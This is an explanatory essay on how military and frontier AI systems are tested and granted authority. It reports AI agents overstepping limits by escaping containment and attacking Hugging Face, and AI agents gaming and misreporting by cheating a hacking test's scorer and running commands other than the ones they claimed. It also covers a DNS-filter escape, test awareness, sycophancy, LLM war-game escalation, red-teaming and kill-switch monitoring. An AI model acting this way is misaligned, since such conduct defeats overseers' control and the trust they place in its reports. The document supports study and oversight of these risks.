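Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as war games, because such games yield data about models, not people. They are right that these games are poor evidence of what human leaders would do. But an official deciding how much authority to give a model needs evidence about the model, so the objection matters much less for that decision.

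### The experiments of 2024

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Partly in response, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues studied how such models behave when they run countries (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). They tested five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight invented nations and chose actions from a fixed list, while another model described the consequences. The researchers' escalation score rose steeply with the severity of an action, so one nuclear strike outweighed many small provocations.

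All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that most of the models rarely took violent or nuclear actions. Those rare actions are the most important result for anyone granting authority, because supervisors have little reason to expect a sudden attack from a model that acts peacefully in most games. The paper also argues that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armies deployed these models. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the simulation had no human staff who could reject a model's choice.

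In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams in the same crisis. The models were broadly similar to the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that instructing a model to be cautious may not make it cautious.

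### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

A turn had four steps:

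1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which could be different.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once and adjusted each side's territory and forces.

Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

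The models picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. This table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached four of the levels:

| Level | Score | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 125 or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
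| Tactical nuclear use | 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. A King's College London press summary gave 95 percent as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats, which understates the result.

All-out war happened three times, less often than the table suggests, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Testers need to record the choice and the outcome separately, because they would correct a bad choice by changing the model and a bad outcome by changing the system around it.

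GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, its median peak score was 175, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it won six out of eight. It never reached all-out war in six plays of open-ended games, counting both sides of its game against itself. Even if those six results were independent, they would be compatible with a rate of all-out war as high as 39 percent, and they could not show how a deadline would change its play.

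Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. He is still right that evaluators should test a model under different time limits before they call it restrained.

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even when it was losing badly. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated every concession as a disaster for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that kept track of the territory could have learned within a few turns that restraint lost territory.

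### How goals and wording change the result

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found some support for this explanation. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and let each side set its own agenda. There were nuclear demonstrations but no war. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, there were neither demonstrations nor war. In the third version, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

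League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a sensible next experiment that would keep the model and scenario fixed and vary the goals and the menu separately. This makes four versions of the game, and they estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough.

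Panda and Reddie put more weight on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials are often more doubtful in private, but models cannot learn from unpublished conversations. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be complete if the same kind of training produced calm play in League and Dawson's first two versions.

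A prompt may also have pushed a model towards restraint in a game at George Mason University near Washington in November 2025. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives, in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that the model made no nuclear threats in five turns. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned some oil exports and staged media footage. Experts on Russia found it too logical and measured to be fully convincing. The organisers' prompt included a penalty for escalation, which Wolfe considers a likely reason for the model's caution.

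The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a dispute over an invented resource and a scale of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. The history of the crisis stayed the same and only the language changed. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English.

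Several of Touchent's nine models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a safeguard unless testers have tried the other ways staff might reasonably ask.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, uses a questionnaire rather than a war game. It has 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, each in several versions that vary the country the model is advising and some of the wording. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers.

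In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Actual use was below 2 percent for every model. These are shares of answers, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, and a typical game involved about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. Differences in the models, scenarios and rules presumably explain the rest of the gap.

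The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asks only once cannot notice this, though asking again would be an easy check. But consistency alone is not reassuring, because the most consistent model in these scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

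How often the models chose nuclear options depended more on which country they were advising than on how threatening the wording was. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by about 8 percentage points at most. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, since real nuclear doctrines differ too. They also have no answers from human experts for comparison, so it is hard to judge whether any of these rates is too high.

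### Whether these are the systems armies would use

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. Its author prefers concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and supplies the model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games. A real military staff would also add its own instructions, secret data and software tools, and officers would review the results. Jensen and colleagues agree that a system set up this way may behave differently from the models they tested.

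Researchers in this field reply that models can influence a decision without making it. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to take on more of the work that informs those decisions, such as selecting targets and assessing escalation. Rivera and colleagues warn that busy officials might carry out a model's suggestions with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. Holbrook's drone experiments suggest this worry is realistic.

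The objection is a good reason not to apply Payne's percentages to a targeting platform such as Maven, but it is a weak reason to skip the games. If the published experiments tested the wrong system, an armed force can run the same games on the right one, with the instructions, data and officers it plans to use. Its system might be more or less aggressive than the models Payne tested, and nobody can tell which from the published results.

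### The Marines and the robot

War games mostly test judgment, while red teams try to make a system fail. One of the best-known red-team examples comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme to help small units detect people approaching them. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* tells the story, based on an account from Phil Root, a DARPA official. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

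For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system so engineers could train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, Root challenged eight Marines to approach the robot and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and one walked behind a small fir tree he had stripped.

The system had learned what a walking person looks like, so it failed to detect Marines who no longer looked like one. A seventh day of ordinary walking would have added data but probably not exposed this weakness, because nobody would have had a reason to somersault. The system missed all eight attempts, which is enough to show that it should not guard anything alone, although eight detections would have been far too few to prove it reliable.

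Scharre cautions that the trial doesn't show what AI could do even by 2023, and detectors have presumably improved since. The method remains more useful than the result. The test cost almost nothing, the attackers had a clear goal, and they were ordinary users of military equipment who didn't need to understand the software. Root also ran it before anyone depended on the sensor, so a failure had no serious consequences.

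### SABER

In 2025 DARPA began a more systematic effort, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to create an exemplary AI red team for the Pentagon. Researchers have known since 2014 that an attacker who controls an AI system's input can manipulate its output. They have since shown that attackers can also corrupt training data, mislead sensors with physical objects and copy a model. But most of those tests took place in controlled conditions, and DARPA's official programme page, *SABER*, describes the risks to AI systems on a real battlefield as "largely unknown".

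DARPA selects several research groups to form the red team, which attacks self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The attackers have to consider several sensors at once, because fooling a camera may achieve little if the lidar still detects the obstacle.

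DARPA plans to vary how much information the attackers get about the system from one exercise to the next, which is one of the programme's best features. If an attack works only for people who have the full design, keeping the design secret may be enough for a limited trial. But if outsiders can do the same damage after watching the vehicle for a day, the vehicle needs to be fixed before the trial.

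SABER is also supposed to measure consequences for the mission. *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA's call for proposals, places the red team within operational testing, where it is to assess how weaknesses unique to AI affect operations. A drone may complete its patrol despite misreading one image in ten, or return home because of a single misreading at the wrong moment. In a DARPA announcement, the programme manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said he wants to know how an enemy could combine several weaknesses "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

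Bastian also said there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already deployed on the battlefield for such weaknesses, which means those systems passed their gates without this kind of evidence. DARPA does not appear to have published SABER's results, so it is not publicly known whether the red team has defeated any vehicle or a service has delayed one as a result.

### Crowdsourced attacks on medical chatbots

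The Pentagon's AI office took a different approach, using many attackers and little specialist equipment. It paid bounties for findings in a first exercise in spring 2024. A later exercise covered two possible uses of language models in military medicine: summarising doctors' notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, ran it. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts, compared three popular models, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

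Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) reported that, according to a January 2025 announcement by officials, the participants had made more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. That is about four per participant. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions people asked, how many findings described the same fault, and how many could have harmed a patient, such as a summary that leaves out a drug allergy, rather than being minor, such as awkward phrasing.

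The choice of attackers was excellent, though. A clinician can recognise a dangerous omission that a software engineer would miss, and many of the participants might later have to work with such tools.

Both uses were only proposals, so the exercise had no fielded system to stop. The Pentagon expected it to produce sets of test questions for judging future suppliers and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). These could be valuable because they would test suppliers on problems that real users found. But the public announcements did not include a score that would disqualify a supplier.

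The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon fill this gap by setting standard safety thresholds for purchases and having red teams attack systems before deployment. The threshold matters more than the number of red-team attacks, because officials can ignore a finding that doesn't block a purchase or deployment, as the Army ignored early test warnings about Patriot.

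### What would count as evidence at a gate

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that games with language models can expose failures but are not safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. He wants an auditable safety case before any such game informs planning or policy. He warns that a model may both choose a side's action and decide what happens next, so its assumptions become facts in the simulation. He also warns of "decision laundering", which presumably means that running a decision through a game gives it authority it has not earned.

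His distinction suggests a practical rule. A bad result in a game or a red-team exercise can be enough to close a gate, but a good result should open one only alongside other evidence. Either kind of result is useful only if the official at the gate knows how the testers got it:

| What testers should report | What the official can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, instructions, data and tools | Whether the tested system is the one that troops will use |
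| What the system could do without asking, and who could stop it | Whether the test covered the authority now under discussion |
| A definition of failure, written before the test | Whether anyone changed the standard after seeing the results |
| Results with different goals, deadlines, roles and languages | Whether good behaviour depends on one wording |
| The number of separate scenarios, not just the number of runs | How much independent evidence there is |
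| Results for experienced staff in the same scenarios | Whether the system is better or worse than the present method |
| The attackers' skills, time and inside knowledge, with their failed attempts | How hard it was to defeat the system |
| A new attack after each repair, preferably by different people | Whether engineers fixed the weakness or only blocked one example |

Suppose a command wants to let a planning tool send reconnaissance drones without asking an officer first. The official in charge decides beforehand that the tool will not get this authority if it orders even one drone across the border. Testers run each of 60 scenarios five times with a deadline and five times without. In four of the 600 runs, all with a deadline, the tool orders a drone across the border.

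The supplier points out that the tool behaved correctly in more than 99 percent of runs. The official still refuses to let the trial advance, because real crises usually have deadlines. Engineers then add a separate limit in the drones' flight software that rejects any route across the border. A new red team gets two weeks and a full copy of the tool's instructions to defeat it. If the red team fails, the official allows a month of real flights. An officer still approves every launch during that month, while the tool records which drones it would have sent by itself.

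## How frontier AI developers widen and withdraw what a model may do

Frontier AI developers also widen a model's authority in stages. A new model usually runs in closed research systems first, then the company's staff use it, and finally the public does. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed research system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. After another escape in September, it stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days.

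### From research to staff use to release

In November 2026, OpenAI described its current stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The table is based on a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed systems, with training cut off from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
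| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company use it | Alignment, filters, and investigation after the event |

A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each new stage. Before staff may use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security limits and replays records of real programming work to see how it would have behaved. Before release, the company runs more tests, brings in outside testers for the most capable models and re-examines the alerts from internal use. Internal deployment is therefore a form of limited fielding, with the company's own staff as the first users.

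Some abilities stay restricted after release. OpenAI gives its strongest cyber-defence and life-science tools only to vetted experts. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first.

The people who decide whether a model passes a gate all belong to the company developing it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 policy that the company is now rewriting, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The armed services were in a similar position before Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983.

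A missile on a test range can usually hurt only the people nearby, which is partly why Directive 3000.09 exempts experiments from its senior approvals. But an AI model that can attack computers can harm outsiders while it is still in research, long before anyone decides to release it. It may not have finished its safety training, and researchers may run it on a larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on one mathematical problem.

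### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began with a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code, or "flag", to prove it had succeeded. As OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the test depended heavily on containment.

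The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. They bypassed both limits through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software components. They could use it to reach the internet and to write files that other agents could read.

Artifactory became unstable and stopped on 4 July. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day, but the activity continued. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an agent set up a new message board in Artifactory on 8 July, after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated the incident with two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

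More than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours, and they quickly worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They already had the flags, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly expected the scorer to fail anyone who had plainly cheated. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could collect information about the scoring.

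In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents pretended to run one command while running another. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a record falsified to fool a scoring program can also mislead a person who reads it later.

OpenAI then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, and examined the remaining workloads one at a time, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, and withdrew its researchers' access to it.

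Restoring workloads one by one was a good decision because it required evidence that each could run safely under the new controls. A single restart date would have pressured the engineers to approve the difficult cases along with the easy ones.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. The company had another reason for caution, since early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

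### The September escape and the slow halt

The August announcement also included a rule for stopping a model. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule rightly makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure.

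A month later the rule failed its first publicly known test. On 20 September, a research agent working on a training task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) gives the sequence:

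1. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
2. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later.
3. The automatic shutdown did not work.
4. The run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

Detection therefore worked well, but the halt came about two hours later than the August rule allowed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Before restarting, engineers had to confirm that their fixes worked, and red teams had to complete further attacks on the containment. OpenAI also decided to replace the model involved with a fresh training run instead of resuming its training. The engineers added internet blocks in two independent layers, so that one mistake in a filter would no longer be enough to let a model reach the internet.

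To make halts faster, OpenAI built a central system, described in *Control Room*. It connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Because the halt happens in the shared infrastructure, it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. Engineers are trying to remove the remaining delay, which comes from a temporary store of permissions.

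As a fallback, the research models stop producing output if Control Room goes down. This is a sensible choice for research, where stopping a model wastes time and money but does not risk a collision, whereas a stopped vessel can drift into another.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. If an alert again took 15 minutes and the teams used their full half-hour, the same escape would last about 46 minutes. That is still a long time, because the agents in July needed only a few hours to share a method of cheating. Monitoring software can now stop a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. This would remove most of the wait if the automatic halt works this time.

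On 28 September, shortly before training restarted, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI reasonably calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour, but this means that the documents do not yet have to meet a fixed standard.

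Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that could require such a pause. That was too confident, since TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### Outside evaluators

Developers have let outsiders test unreleased models for several years. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside testing went further in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, which METR reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR writes in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply the access and computing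 it needs.

The inquiry into the July break-in was narrower. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to their statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They received about 1,300 transcripts but could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

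Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned repairs, which anyone deciding on a restart most needs to know. In a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one critic argued that an inquiry can't be independent if the company can refuse to invite the investigators next time. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. Both points are fair. OpenAI chose the limits of the investigation, and the investigators were candid about them.

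The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to more lasting arrangements, which Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

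| Arrangement | Access | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into the July break-in | Three investigators for six days, on agreed questions | Redactions, which the investigators had to summarise |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff with access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, but no veto over reports |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and it can ask for publication to be delayed |

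Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence and power, because a bank can't end its examiner's visit and a regulator can act on what the examiner finds. The evaluators can only publish their findings, and the company decides whether to train or release a model. By contrast, the Pentagon's test director can at least delay full production of a major weapon.

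Publication can still change a decision. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was low. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. An evaluator with that influence could do a lot of good at a gate, as long as its review arrives before the model passes to the next stage.

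### A release that OpenAI took back

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had approved the update on mostly favourable evidence. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often reward an answer that agrees with them. The user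 trial had the same weakness, because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI rolled back the update in two steps. On the evening of 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Within five days of the release, hundreds of millions of users had the old model back without having to do anything. OpenAI also decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block future releases even if the metrics were good.

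A developer can withdraw what a model may do only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, stop it or replace it with an older version. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the developer later finds a fault and publishes a corrected model, people who prefer the faulty one can keep it.

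In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later, The Verge reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta could ask websites to remove their copies but could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it closely, and its users do not depend on a company that might change or withdraw it. But developers cannot recall weights once they are published, so the evidence required before publication has to cover everything the model could do after others have modified it.

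### Utah's prescriptions and Waymo's freeways

Civilian regulators have some useful experience with narrower systems. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes how the oversight loosens:

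| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most errors should do limited harm, which makes the small numbers of prescriptions easier to defend. By the calculation used for the Sergeant York, 100 prescriptions without a serious error are compatible with an error rate as high as 3 percent, and 500 with about 0.6 percent. Those error rates may be tolerable for a skin cream but would be far too high for a heart drug.

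The AI should move to the next stage only after it has prescribed for a set number of patients and physicians have made no more than a set number of corrections. The patient count is a clear threshold, but the corrections matter more. If physicians changed 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI should not move on just because it had reached patient 101.

Waymo's driverless taxis are a recent example of partial rollback. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

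Waymo withdrew its cars only from the kind of road where the fault appeared. The same article gives Waymo's own estimate that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles. That average is a good reason to leave the city service running, but it was little help in predicting how the cars would handle a closed freeway.

Waymo could withdraw from freeways because a map shows where they are. A developer can likewise remove one of a model's tools, such as internet access. Removing an ability is harder, because a thief and a program's owner can use the same words to ask a model to find a flaw in the program.

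### How frontier models differ from military systems

A drone boat has a limited set of tasks, and its testers can list most of the situations it should meet, but people use a frontier model for almost anything, now for hours or days at a time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that limited staff use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take actions that nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Staging worked as it should, but the failures also showed that passing the earlier tests had been a poor guide to how the model would behave in real work.

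Copies of a model can also fail together. Identical drones share software faults too, but they rarely recruit one another. In July, most of the agents that used the message board joined the same attack, and some persuaded others to help, though at least one read about the attack, called it malicious and stayed out. Results from 1,200 copies are therefore much weaker evidence than results from 1,200 independent trials. If the correlation between the copies' behaviour were only 0.1, the correction applied earlier to the Sergeant York would make them equivalent to about ten independent trials.

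The same problem can affect the monitors. The investigators of the July incident had so little time that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. In one case, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion, the AI analyst did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators had no specific evidence that it did this on purpose. But a monitor that resembles the system it watches may fail to flag misbehaviour to which it is also prone, much as similar Patriot radars confirmed one another's false missile detection. An independent kind of monitor would be safer, as in runtime assurance.

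Models can also recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have improved a lot since then.

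Unlike a Sergeant York gun, which could not detect that it was in a trial, a model may detect a test and behave well because of it, and the result is then little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The July incident shows that a test can also provoke bad behaviour. According to the forum discussion, the investigators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, so many agents could complete their task only by cheating. Testers should therefore compare test results with records of ordinary use, where privacy rules allow it.

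Frontier models are updated often, as was the X-62A, whose software changed almost daily, but they can have hundreds of millions of users. METR's list of assessments includes GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 15 weeks later, and developers also make smaller changes between named models, such as the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if later training changes a model's capabilities. The second duty is more useful because two or three new versions could appear within six months.

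Users may also resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, though OpenAI had withdrawn one version of it months earlier for being too agreeable. An air force can ground a fleet by order, but a developer that withdraws a model may lose customers to a rival or disrupt a hospital or bank that relies on it daily. This makes late rollback expensive and gives a company a reason to keep a doubtful model in service.

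### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over who decides that a model is ready to be used in a weapon. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January strategy required suppliers to accept any lawful use, which was incompatible with Anthropic's restrictions.

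In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that partly autonomous weapons were vital and that fully autonomous ones might one day be needed for national defence. But he argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put troops and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

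The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. On this view, elected leaders and commanders, not company executives, answer for the use of force, and a supplier that could forbid a use might do so in the middle of a war. Trump later turned this concern into policy in NSPM-11, which bars suppliers from disabling or altering military AI without approval.

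Each side had part of the evidence needed for a gate. Anthropic knew more about how Claude fails, and the Pentagon knew more about the missions, the enemy and the alternatives. The Pentagon is right that a company should not command its forces. But a lawful use may still be untested, especially as the department's manual for testing AI does not cover generative models. Anthropic's position would have been stronger if it had published which test results would lead it to lift the ban, because without those criteria nobody could tell what the department would have to prove.

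On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave them up to six months to do so. The length of that period reflects how dependent the government had become. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted all lawful uses, but the contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said this referred to the policies in force at the time, including the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, so a later rewrite would not loosen the limit. It also planned to run the models only on cloud servers, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared staff involved. Under this compromise, the government keeps the main decision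 and the developer stays close enough to notice failures. The contract's limit is weaker than Anthropic's ban, because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

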